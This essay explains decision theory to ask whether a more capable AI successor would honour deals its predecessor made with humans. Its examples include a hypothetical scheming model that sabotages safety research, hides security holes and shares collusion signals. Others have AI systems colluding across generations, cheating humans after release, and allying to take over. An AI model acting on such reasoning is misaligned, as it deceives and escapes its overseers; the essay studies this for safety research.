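# Whether more capable AI agents come to decide alike or differently, and what that means for deals their successors inherit

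## The deal, the successor and the question to be judged

In a deal with an AI model, people offer the model something it wants, such as money or computing power, in exchange for help it would otherwise withhold. AI safety researchers have proposed such deals for *misaligned* models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Some deals leave the AI side with an obligation that may come due only after a far more capable model (the successor) has replaced the one that agreed (the predecessor). A successor inherits a deal if it keeps the terms its predecessor agreed to, though it made no promise itself.

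It is not obvious why a successor would keep its predecessor's word. One proposed reason comes from decision theory, the study of which choices are rational given an agent's beliefs and goals. If the two models decide in similar ways, each one's choice is evidence about the other's, which might give the successor a reason to honor the deal. Whether that reason is a good one depends partly on how the similarity changes as models become more capable.

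### A model too weak to take over

*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025), published by Redwood Research, starts from a hypothetical case. It is March 2028, and an AI company has automated its software engineering with a model named CoCo-Q. The model is misaligned and would like to seize power, but it understands that it could not take over the company, let alone overpower humanity. So it mostly does its work, though it occasionally sabotages research on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) or on alignment, where bad work is hard to spot. It finds several security holes in its data centre but doesn't exploit them, because none would gain it enough to justify the risk of getting caught.

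The safety team cannot tell whether CoCo-Q is scheming, that is, hiding its goals while it waits for a better moment. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, a stronger model that can do AI research without human help. CoCo-R is misaligned too, and eventually takes over.

The three authors think a deal with CoCo-Q could have stopped this. The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. In return, CoCo-Q would demonstrate its own misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, report the security holes and reveal any signals its copies use to collude. Most of the money would sit in escrow until people had good enough tools to check in retrospect whether the model had kept its side. CoCo-Q has reason to consider the deal because its alternatives are poor. An "early" model like CoCo-Q, as the authors use the term, has no more than about a 1% chance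 of ending the period of explosive AI progress with significant control over the future, and it can expect better models to make it obsolete soon.

### Who owes what, and when

The most important promises in the CoCo-Q deal are made by people, who must pay the foundation, leave the escrow alone and not exploit what the model has revealed about itself. Redwood Research treats making these promises credible as the main difficulty, since an AI model has no legal standing to enforce a contract and good reason to suspect a trick. CoCo-R does not have to keep any of them. If the company decides not to deploy CoCo-R because of the evidence from CoCo-Q, the deal has worked, regardless of CoCo-R's views on keeping promises.

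The closest thing to a real trial is an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic, described in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026). They gave Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks it did not want to do, in some versions with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice, and tested whether the offer would stop the model from lying to them. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. The money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to put the objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. So a model can respond to an offer, but this deal began and ended within a single experiment and required nothing of any later model.

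What the AI side owes can also fall due at different times. A follow-up essay, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, separates help that people can verify at once from help that they can verify only in retrospect. A security hole is help of the quick sort: CoCo-Q hands it over and an engineer confirms it that afternoon. A promise to stop sabotaging research takes far longer to check, perhaps years. It is still CoCo-Q's own promise, though, about CoCo-Q's own working life. (Even there some doubt arises about who is bound. As Transformer points out, a deal with one chat session may not bind the model's other sessions. Redwood's proposed remedy is to train the model on documents about the negotiation, so that every copy knows the terms.)

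A successor inherits an obligation only when the AI side must perform after the successor has arrived. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example. People who could still shut down a young AI let it grow into a superintelligence, and in exchange it agrees to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that humans would find wonderful. The piece concludes that people should refuse, partly because such a system probably would not value keeping promises for its own sake. When the AI side is due to perform, the people have already done their part, and the AI is far more capable than the one they bargained with.

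That is the kind of deal for which correlated decisions might matter.

### Choices that are evidence about other choices

The standard puzzle here is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box.

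An agent following *causal decision theory* (CDT) chooses the act that causes the best expected results. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If *p* is the probability that the box is full, taking only box B is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about the state of the world. Taking only box B is strong evidence that the predictor expected it, so that choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes only box B and usually gets $1,000,000. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that someone who takes both boxes gets the most she can from what they already contain.

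A *Newcomb-like problem* is any choice that someone has predicted, or that similar agents also face, so that the choice is evidence about things it does not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher David Lewis with showing, in 1979, that a prisoner's dilemma against one's own double has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent and its copy sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and cares only about its own payoff. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the copy's second.

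| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| **Agent defects** | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A CDT agent notes that its choice has no effect on the other room. If the copy cooperates, defecting earns 2 instead of 1; if the copy defects, defecting earns 0 instead of −1. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way, and both end with 0. An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so it compares the 1 it earns if both cooperate with the 0 it earns if both defect, and cooperates.

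*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a replacement for both, also leads to cooperation, but for a different reason. An FDT agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that something runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure the other will too, even if the two differ in design. Against a copy, the FDT agent considers only the outcomes in which the agents in both rooms do the same thing, so it cooperates. In Newcomb's problem it takes one box, because the predictor's accurate model of the agent in effect runs the same decision procedure.

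Even if EDT and FDT agents behave alike in both puzzles, they can differ when a correlation does not arise from anyone's reasoning. Suppose a lesion causes people to love smoking and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, while an FDT agent smokes because the lesion neither computes nor predicts her decision. Similarly, if a model and its successor share a quirk, such as a habit of phrasing learned from the same training text, that would not by itself give an FDT agent a reason to cooperate, because the two have to be alike in how they decide.

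An FDT agent does not cooperate with every opponent, either. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) states that it cooperates with a twin but not with a CDT agent, because its choice carries no information about the CDT agent's. In intermediate cases, the decision depends on how likely the two agents' choices are to match. Suppose they match with probability 0.8, whichever choice the first agent makes. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Cooperating is still worth more, though by much less than against a perfect copy, and defecting would be worth more if the probability of a match were low enough.

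FDT does not yet explain how to arrive at a number like 0.8, as its proponents admit. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes the twin as running the agent's algorithm or a close approximation of it. It says that a full statement of FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar and of how to reason about a fixed function returning a different output, and it leaves both to future work. Exact copies can be handled without an account of similarity, but for two models that are generations apart in capability, that account is most of what one would want to know.

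### Paying after the benefit has arrived

In Newcomb's problem and the copy dilemma, the agent chooses without knowing what the other party did. A successor deciding whether to honour an old deal can usually see that the humans kept their side. A third puzzle, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, fits this situation more closely.

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent keeps her money because paying would cause nothing good. An EDT agent also keeps her money, because she already knows she is safe, so paying would no longer be evidence of anything good. Both agents and the driver can foresee this in the desert, so the driver leaves them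 there.

An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best before she received her present information. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, credits the idea to Wei Dai and defines a policy as a mapping from observations to actions. The agent ranks policies by her prior beliefs. If the driver errs equally often in both directions, then by the hitchhiker's prior beliefs a policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and a policy of not paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. So the updateless agent pays once she is in the city, even though she has nothing further to gain. A critic can object that she is throwing away $1,000 for certain, and she can reply that agents who reason like the critic seldom reach the city.

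The same agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and would do so even if box B were transparent and she could see the million inside. She cooperates with a copy of herself because her policy determines what both of them do. Updatelessness overlaps with FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent also pays the driver, and they mention that their preferred version of the theory ranks policies too. But FDT is about which links between choices should count, while updatelessness is about whether an agent should judge its options from what it knows now or from what it knew earlier.

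A successor with a debt to humans is in the hitchhiker's position after the ride, except that the humans could study only its predecessor, whereas the driver studied the person who would later have to pay. Even if CoCo-Q is sincere, that is evidence of how CoCo-R will act only to the extent that CoCo-R decides as CoCo-Q does.

### Goals, theories and procedures

"Decides as CoCo-Q does" could mean several things, and discussions of whether advanced AI systems will converge often slide between them.

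*Goals* are what an agent is trying to bring about. If predecessor and successor want the same state of the world, the conflict in the payoff table disappears, because neither gains anything at the other's expense. Being alike in a looser sense does not remove the conflict. The two copies in the dilemma have identical characters, but they are in conflict because each wants a high payoff for itself.

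The *decision theory* an agent endorses is a general rule, such as CDT or EDT. Two agents can endorse the same theory and still choose differently. For example, two EDT agents might face the payoff table above, one believing there is an 80% chance that its counterpart's choice will match its own and the other putting the chance at 60%. The first expects 0.6 from cooperating and 0.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. The second expects 0.2 from cooperating and 0.8 from defecting, so it defects. Agents with different theories can also choose alike, as EDT and FDT agents do when each faces a copy of itself.

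A *decision procedure* is everything that turns an agent's situation into a choice: its decision theory, prior beliefs, model of the problem and any shortcuts it uses. Correlation between two agents' choices depends on all of these, or at least on the parts that bear on the choice at hand. Agreement about decision theory is only one ingredient, so a survey of what models say about Newcomb's problem would not settle whether their actual choices correlate, and neither would proof that they share a goal. In Yudkowsky and Soares's picture, a decision function takes beliefs and goals as inputs and returns an action, so two agents with the same function may still choose differently if their inputs differ. A weak model deciding whether to offer a promise and a powerful one deciding whether to keep it may have different inputs.

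### Three ways an early model might count on its successor

Before CoCo-Q accepts a human offer, it will compare the offer with what it could get by helping CoCo-R instead, and the same distinctions help with that comparison. Redwood Research sets two conditions for helping CoCo-R to benefit CoCo-Q. CoCo-R must take over or put a later model on track to do so, and the models that end up in power must be willing to act on CoCo-Q's goals. The essay considers three ways they could come to be willing.

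One route is that the successor happens to have similar goals. The paper calls this "convergence", meaning convergence of goals only, and treats its likelihood as hard to estimate. Self-regarding preferences almost rule it out, because if CoCo-Q wants certain experiences for itself, a successor with the same kind of preference will want them for itself, not for CoCo-Q. If training in effect draws a model's goals at random from the wide range compatible with good performance, a match is unlikely, and a company could lower the odds further by changing the training data between generations. But CoCo-Q's existence is some evidence that this sort of training produces this sort of goal, so a match is more likely than a random draw would suggest.

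Another route is trade. CoCo-Q quietly weakens the company's defences, and CoCo-R, once in power, rewards it. This requires CoCo-R to be misaligned, to win, and to believe that rewarding a past favour is rational. The authors guess that this is generally less promising than trade with humans, because the two models cannot agree on terms in advance. They compare CoCo-Q to a traitor in a besieged city who hopes the conquering army will be grateful. They admit the comparison may be dubious, and the historical record for such traitors is mixed. They also reject the suggestion that a model good at colluding with its own copies would be equally good at coordinating with future models it has never met, because coordinating without any causal contact takes several difficult skills beyond picking the same obvious signal as a copy. In a variant, CoCo-Q would cooperate with other early schemers that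 have different values but face the same decision, reasoning that their choices are correlated. The authors note that this rests on controversial philosophical assumptions.

CoCo-Q's remaining option is to align the successor with itself by interfering in its training. The company has just failed at the equivalent task while working openly, and CoCo-Q would have to work covertly and with less feedback. CoCo-Q may also not have had time to work out what it values, so it would be hard for it to know what to aim for.

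Similar decision procedures matter for trade. CoCo-R could have quite different goals from CoCo-Q and still reason the same way, and that similarity might make it rational for CoCo-R to honor a debt. If correlation gives successors a reason to keep their predecessors' bargains with people, it may also give an early model more reason to expect a reward from a hostile successor, and so less reason to accept the human offer. From here on, "convergence" means that decision procedures become more alike as capability grows, and "divergence" means that they become less alike.

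Opinion is divided on whether to expect convergence. Ruthenis (2023), in *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying*, argues that good reasoners approach the same methods because there is one reality to get right, while poor reasoners are each biased in their own way. Sufficiently advanced systems could then predict one another by examining themselves, and could make deals without communicating. Weaker systems, which might include a predecessor, would be left out.

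The opposing view is that a decision theory is more like a set of values than a belief about the world, so agents need not converge on the same one as they become more intelligent. An agent that starts with CDT and one that starts with EDT might each redesign itself skillfully and still end up with different rules. A successor could then fully understand its predecessor's deal and see no reason to keep it.

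## Working out which choices must be correlated, and how strongly

In a deal where the AI side performs its part last, people might agree to deploy a more powerful successor in return for the predecessor's promise that the successor will hand over a share of whatever it gains. Once people have deployed the successor and it has made those gains, it must decide whether to hand over the share.

The successor's decision could be evidence about four other choices: its predecessor's choice to make the promise, people's choice to accept it, the choices other capable models are making about their own deals, and the choices the successor's replacements will make about promises they inherit from it. Evidence about one of these choices gives the successor a reason to keep the promise only if the successor gains when the other party chooses one way rather than the other, and if it still makes sense to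 treat that choice as open.

The successor certainly gained from the promise and its acceptance, since without them it might never have run, but it can look up what both parties did. Nobody knows yet what other models and later successors will do, but it is less obvious what the successor gains from their choices. If a rival company's model gives its developers what it owes them, that may not benefit the successor unless each model can do the other a favour. A later successor matters more directly, because it may decide whether this one's promises are kept. This successor can also influence that decision in ordinary ways, such as by setting a precedent.

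| Other party's choice | Does the successor know the outcome? | CDT | Ordinary EDT | Updateless, or FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor's promise | Yes, from the record | No reason to pay | No reason to pay | A reason, if the predecessor would not have promised for a successor that would not pay |
| People's acceptance | Yes, because it is running | No reason to pay | No reason to pay | A reason, if people would have been less likely to accept a successor that would not pay |
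| Other capable models' choices now | Usually not | No reason, unless they react to what it does | A reason, if the link is strong and their choices benefit it | The same, if they decide by a similar procedure |
| Later successors' choices | No | A reason, if its conduct will influence theirs | A reason, if the link is strong enough | A reason, if they decide by a similar procedure |

The last column covers both FDT and updatelessness because they give the same answer for debts of this kind, as they do for the driver in the desert.

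### How strong a link has to be

In Newcomb's problem, even a very weak correlation between the prediction and the choice is enough to favor taking only box B. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, taking only box B is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both boxes is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The first is larger when *p* exceeds 50.05%, the threshold that *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022) gives for the usual prizes.

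The copy dilemma requires a much stronger correlation. If the two choices match with probability *m*, whichever choice the first agent makes, cooperating is worth *m* − (1 − *m*) = 2*m* − 1 and defecting is worth 2(1 − *m*). Cooperating is better only if *m* is above 0.75.

An EDT agent cooperates only if the correlation between its choice and the other agent's is larger than the cost of cooperating divided by the value of the other's cooperation. The correlation here is *a* − *b*, where *a* is the probability that the other agent cooperates given that this one does, and *b* is the probability that the other cooperates given that this one defects. In the dilemma, cooperating costs 1 and the other agent's cooperation is worth 2, so the correlation must be larger than 1/2. In Newcomb's problem, the cost is $1,000 and the benefit is $1,000,000, so the correlation need only be larger than 1/1,000.

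Two models can agree often even when the gap between *a* and *b* is zero. Suppose each defects 95% of the time, for unrelated reasons. They make the same choice in 90.5% of cases, well above the 75% threshold, but neither one's choice is evidence about the other's. Both *a* and *b* are 5%, so the gap is zero and an EDT agent defects. (The 75% threshold assumes that a match is equally likely whichever way the agent chooses, which is false here.) Anyone who measures two models' similarity by counting matching answers could be badly misled by such a pair.

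Weak correlations can justify cooperating if there are enough of them. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts a game from the writer Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people each send in a C or a D without communicating. A C gives every other player $2, and a D gives the sender $5. Each player gets $5 if all send D and $38 if all send C. Sending C gives up $5, so an EDT player gains by sending it if doing so raises the number of C's they expect from the other 19 players by more than 2.5, or about 13 percentage points per player. With more agents, the correlation can be much weaker. If one agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, the expected number of cooperators rises by ten million. But Oesterheld is writing about agents spread across a vast universe, and thinks the conditions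 for this kind of cooperation usually do not hold on Earth. A successor that shares the world with a handful of comparable models would need a strong correlation with at least some of them.

### Reasons in common

Correlation depends on why an agent acts as well as on what it does. Oesterheld suspects that no simple rule describes how different agents' choices correlate, but he does say that if an agent does something only for reason X, its choice gives no information about what agents who don't know or care about X will do. For example, if Anna bandages her wounded right arm, that is no reason to expect Bob, whose left arm is wounded, to bandage his right.

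This weakens the link between a predecessor's choice and its successor's more than one might expect. The predecessor promised in order to get something in return, but the successor has nothing left to gain from the deal. Even if the two models have identical decision procedures, they face different problems, so the fact that the predecessor promised doesn't imply that the successor would keep the promise. A more general rule that both apply could connect the two choices, for instance that an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to earlier.

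The same reasoning prevents an agent from making an exception of itself. Oesterheld imagines a player named Dennis who notices that he would do best if everyone but him cooperated. If he acts on that thought, the others act on the same thought about themselves and defect too. A successor that hopes other models will honour their bargains while it breaks its own is in Dennis's position, if those models reason as it does.

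An agent can't break its correlation with similar agents by defecting. In a comment on Redwood Research's deals essay, a reader makes this point about civilisations that break their promises to early AIs. Such a civilisation learns that similar ones probably break their promises too, so it has not "decorrelated" itself from them. This is bad news only if it stood to gain from the others keeping their promises.

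It is also unclear whether a link can hold between agents with different goals, which is when a successor would need one. The literature on *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) contains two different guesses. ECL is the proposal that agents too far apart to interact can still gain by cooperating if they decide alike. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni 2025) sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. The draft essay *Implications of ECL* is more hopeful. It notes that the argument for cooperating looks much the same whatever one's values are, and guesses that a person's decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same ones.

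Both are guesses about agents in general, not measurements. But 10% would be far too low for the copy dilemma, which requires a gap of more than 0.5. Even if an agent's choice completely determined what like-minded agents do, the gap for an agent with other values would be only 0.1.

### What the successor already knows

Once an agent knows a fact directly, that knowledge *screens off* indirect evidence for it, meaning the indirect evidence no longer matters. For example, seeing a neighbour carry an umbrella is evidence of rain, but not to someone already standing in the rain.

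Oesterheld shows how this affects cooperation with a variant of the letter game. A player writes C on a postcard and takes it to the post office, where a worker who has read these postcards for years can predict the replies almost perfectly. He tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect, and lets her change her answer. Before he told her this, her own choice was evidence about what the others would do. His prediction is much better evidence, and her choice adds almost nothing to it, so an EDT player changes her C to a D. She would also defect if he had told her that all 19 would cooperate.

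Afterwards she may realise that he told everyone something similar, and that this is why most of them defected. The information was useful to each player but bad for the group. Oesterheld summarises this as "lack of knowledge is evidential power."

A successor with access to its predecessor's records already knows that the predecessor promised and that people accepted. The probability that people accepted is 1 whether or not it pays, so the gap is zero, and no price is low enough to make paying worthwhile on that account. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the published version of the draft essay above, concludes more generally that people who use EDT can influence only what they have not yet learned about. It adds that there is not yet a formal decision theory whose users cannot be harmed by information.

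The record may leave the successor unsure whether its predecessor meant the promise or secretly broke some other term of the deal. But good news on those points is worth little to a model that already has its gains.

Self-knowledge can also screen off the link between two agents' choices. Two copies of a language model have the same weights, but they usually pick their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently. Suppose the model has run itself on the copy dilemma thousands of times and knows that it cooperates in exactly half of the runs. Its choice this time is then no evidence about the copy's choice, just as one toss of a coin known to be fair is no evidence about another, so an EDT agent defects. If it knew only that its rate of cooperation was either 0% or 100%, its choice would tell it what the copy chooses, and it would cooperate.

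In the cases in between, the model may cooperate or defect. Suppose it considers every cooperation rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. It should then put the probability that its copy cooperates at two-thirds if it cooperates itself, and at one-third if it defects. The match probability is therefore about 67%, below the 75% it needs to cooperate, so it defects even against a copy with exactly the same weights. A more capable model, or one that its developers have tested more thoroughly, will probably know its own tendencies better. For an EDT agent, that knowledge narrows the gap between the two probabilities, even if the two models are no less alike.

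### Committing before the facts come in

Oesterheld offers a solution to the problem in his own postal worker example. Before going to the post office, every player can commit to cooperating whatever the worker says, so that a pessimistic prediction is no longer self-fulfilling. Each player knows nothing about the others before the visit, so her commitment is evidence that they are committing too.

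He supports the general policy with a case called *counterfactual mugging*. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying gains the agent nothing. An agent that committed beforehand still pays, and so does an updateless agent, even if it never thought of committing before the toss.

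The reply applies less widely to CDT agents. A CDT agent would bind itself only if someone were going to copy it or predict its choices from a later version of itself, because only then would the commitment have an effect. By the time a successor exists, people have already accepted the deal, so any commitment the successor makes comes too late to have influenced them.

Oesterheld's notes, *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, apply the argument to advanced AI. He worries that a superintelligence may know in great detail how humans behave, and so have no need to cooperate to make human cooperation more likely. He answers that AIs will probably think about correlated decisions before they use their superior knowledge to work out how many humans cooperate, and that they should commit at that point. He concedes that AIs may correlate with humans significantly less than other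 evolved minds do.

That order of events looks doubtful for a successor that inherits a deal, because a language model learns facts and ways of reasoning from the same training text. Redwood Research's remedy for the problem of many copies, training the model on documents about the negotiation, would make this worse if developers used it on the successor. Before it could reason about commitment at all, the successor might already know that people had kept their side. Unlike an EDT agent, an updateless agent can still ask what it would have committed to if it had not known this.

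How far back an updateless agent should go is also unsettled. One comment under Soares's essay quotes a writer who is happy to judge decisions from roughly what he knew in 2012, but is much less sure about going back to his first coherent beliefs, or to a state in which he did not know basic facts of arithmetic. If a successor goes back only to the end of its training, it already knows that people accepted the deal, so it gains nothing by keeping its side. For their acceptance to give it a reason to keep the deal, it has to judge from a standpoint at which they might still have refused.

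### Whether people could tell

Updatelessness only reopens the question, because from the earlier standpoint the successor still has to ask whether people's decision depended on what it would later do. Soares thinks that discussions of cooperative AI tend to skip this step. He uses *logical decision theory* to mean whichever theory in the family of FDT and updateless decision theory turns out to be correct, and he argues that agents following it are not inherently friendly to each other. Such an agent will take both of Newcomb's boxes if box B was filled without any prediction of its choice, and it will defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

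In his main example, a misaligned AI that wants only paperclips offers people half the universe if they let it out of a box. They inspect its code without fully understanding it and estimate a 50% chance that it will keep the deal. That gives them an expected quarter of the universe, which seems better than they could expect from the next AI, so they let it out. Long afterwards, the AI considers whether they would have kept it in the box if it had been going to cheat them. It concludes that they would have released it anyway, because many treacherous AIs would have looked the same to them and led them to the same estimate, so it keeps the whole universe.

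The condition can be put as a formula. Let *V* be what the successor gains if people accept the deal, and *c* the price it later has to pay. Let *q*₁ be the probability that people accept if the successor would pay, and *q*₀ the probability that they accept if it would not. A policy of paying is worth *q*₁(*V* − *c*) and a policy of not paying is worth *q*₀*V*. Paying is the better policy only if

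*q*₁(*V* − *c*) > *q*₀*V*, or equivalently *c*/*V* < 1 − *q*₀/*q*₁.

Suppose people are fairly trusting and not very perceptive, so that they have a *q*₁ = 0.9 chance of accepting a successor that would pay and a *q*₀ = 0.8 chance of accepting one that would not. If the price is half the gain, paying is worth 0.9 × 0.5*V* = 0.45*V* and not paying is worth 0.8*V*, so the successor should cheat. If the price is 1% of the gain, paying is worth 0.9 × 0.99*V* = 0.891*V*, so it should pay. The two policies are worth the same when the price is one-ninth of the gain, or about 11%. Paying half the gain would be worthwhile only if people were more than twice as likely to accept a successor that would pay as one that would not. In Soares's example, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are equal, so the successor should not pay any price.

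It is easy to put the wrong numbers into this formula. Soares says the AI holds its own code fixed and asks whether people could tell what that particular code implied. People might well be better than chance at telling trustworthy AIs from treacherous ones in general, but he says that is not the relevant accuracy. If people would release the AI only if it were readable, it would gain from being readable, but it would gain more from only seeming so. And if nobody understands its weights, it can't offer any argument that a treacherous AI couldn't also offer. Soares adds that anyone who could read a mind well enough to verify its half of such a bargain could probably build an AI that did good things without a bargain.

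The less people ask for, the less sensitive their decision has to be to what the AI would do, so Soares considers a request for a single star system. He estimates that this is one part in 40 billion trillion of the reachable universe, which is about the chance of calling 75 coin tosses in a row. People's decision would need to be only that sensitive. He still expects the AI to refuse, because a superintelligence could examine how people made their decision, see that they never looked in the right place, and become confident enough that nothing it did would have changed their minds.

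The first commenter under the essay disputes this. The commenter accepts that decision theory won't secure large shares of the universe, but thinks Soares fails to defeat the case for tiny ones, between a millionth and a trillionth, and nearly concedes the point at the end. The formula suggests why the disagreement is hard to settle. A successor that investigates how people reached their decision and uses what it finds is updating on the record again. One that judges from what it could have known beforehand would still see a small chance that people were paying proper attention, and a small chance is enough if the share is small enough. So the case for tiny shares seems to depend on how thoroughly updateless the successor is.

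### Reading the successor through its predecessor

When a successor inherits a deal, people can inspect only its predecessor, so how much they can infer about the successor depends on how similar the two models are.

Suppose that people accept with probability 0.9 if the *predecessor* is of a kind that would pay in the successor's place, and 0.8 if it is not. Suppose also that the successor is of the same kind as its predecessor with probability *m*, whichever kind that is. With *m* = 0.8, the chance that people accept is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.88 when the successor would pay, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82 when it would not. The highest price worth paying falls from 11% of the gain to a little under 7%. With *m* = 0.5, the predecessor's kind gives no information about the successor's, so both chances are 0.85 and no price is worth paying.

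More generally, *q*₁ − *q*₀ equals 2*m* − 1 times the difference between people's probability of accepting when the predecessor would pay and when it would not. If people cannot tell these two cases apart, the successor has no reason to pay, however similar the models are. With the numbers above, a price of 1% of the gain would require *m* to exceed only about 54%, while a price of half the gain would be too high even if the models matched perfectly. If people could predict the predecessor well, accepting with probability 0.9 if it would pay and 0.1 if it would not, they could ask for as much as 65% of the gain at *m* = 0.8.

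For an FDT successor, *m* should leave out any match that comes only from a shared quirk.

### Disagreeing about how correlated two agents are

All of these calculations require someone to supply probabilities, and two capable agents may supply different ones without either making a mistake that experience would reveal.

Imagine that Alice and Bob are programs that can read each other's code but cannot run it to the end. Alice notices that their code has a similar structure, and concludes that if she cooperates, Bob probably will too. Each program's output is a mathematical fact. Her belief is about how Bob's output would vary with hers, but she will only ever cooperate or defect, not both. If she cooperates, she finds out what Bob does in that case, but she never finds out what he would have done if she had defected, because it is mathematically impossible for her program to output anything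 else.

An agent's ordinary predictions get corrected when they are wrong, but its beliefs about what would have happened had it acted differently do not. Two agents could therefore come to agree about everything they can check while still disagreeing about how strongly they are correlated. Suppose Alice considers making a commitment that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate. Using her rules of thumb, she predicts that he would react badly, so she drops the idea. Bob, using his own, had predicted that he would respond in kind. They fail to cooperate, and neither learns that Alice was wrong, because she never made the commitment. This can go on indefinitely, even for idealised reasoners whose beliefs about provable mathematics become arbitrarily accurate. Making such agents occasionally act at random would let them discover that cooperation works, but it could also disrupt cooperation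 they already had.

Talking it over may not help, since each agent has to judge what the other's words imply about how its program would behave in cases that have not come up. A small set of rules of thumb may work best for predicting programs of every sort, and all sufficiently capable agents may find it. They would then agree about correlations for practical purposes, but this assumes more than that they agree about the facts.

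Whether a successor honors an inherited deal depends on its own estimates of *m*, *q*₁ and *q*₀. People might study two generations of models, conclude that they match 80% of the time, and on that basis accept a deal priced at 5% of the gain. If the successor estimates 60% instead, the highest price worth paying is about 2.3% of the gain, so it will keep the money.

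## Testing the argument that better reasoners decide more alike

Two agents that disagree about how strongly their choices are correlated may never find out which of them is wrong. Some writers expect this difficulty to shrink as agents become more capable. They think reasoning about a decision is like arithmetic, where people get different answers only when someone makes a mistake. If these writers are right, capable models will come to decide alike without anyone arranging it.

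### Twenty friends and a division problem

The best-known version of this idea is in Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985). The letter game that Oesterheld adapted began as a real experiment with different prizes. Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect), with that one choice counting against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each. If only one defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected.

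Hofstadter compared the game to a division problem. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who both divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Before she does the sum, the girl might guess 49, and she knows that if 49 is right, the boy will get 49 too. Hofstadter thought that if reason alone settles what to do in the letter game, all twenty players must reach the same answer. Either they all send C's, which pays each player $57, or they all send D's, which pays each $19, so he concluded that a rational player sends a C. He called a group of reasoners *superrational* if they rely on one another's rationality, rely on the others to do the same, and so on without end.

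To Hofstadter's disappointment, fourteen of his friends defected and earned $43 each, while the other six cooperated and earned $15 each. Some of the six had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One flipped a coin, and another did not want a magazine to name him as a defector. The result shows that very bright people can miss the argument or reject it. Hofstadter wished afterwards that his letter had stressed how rational the players were, so we can't infer from the result what ideal reasoners would do.

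One defector, Scott Buresh, did something close to what the argument recommends. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. Then he worked out that defecting pays more against any fixed number of cooperators, and defected. He had predicted the others' choices by examining himself, but he didn't think they would have chosen differently if he had.

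### The argument in steps

Ruthenis's essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* applies the same idea to advanced AI systems. The steps of its argument are numbered below.

1. For any given goals and facts, there is a best action.
2. Better reasoners find the best action more often.
3. Mistakes vary more than correct answers do.
4. So strong reasoners who face the same problem choose alike more often than weak ones do.
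5. Strong reasoners can work this out, so each can predict the others by examining its own thinking.

Ruthenis treats a decision as a prediction of which available action would best serve the agent's goals. Since all agents are predicting the same reality, they become more alike as they get better at predicting it. They don't need to want to cooperate for this to happen, because each improves its reasoning for its own purposes.

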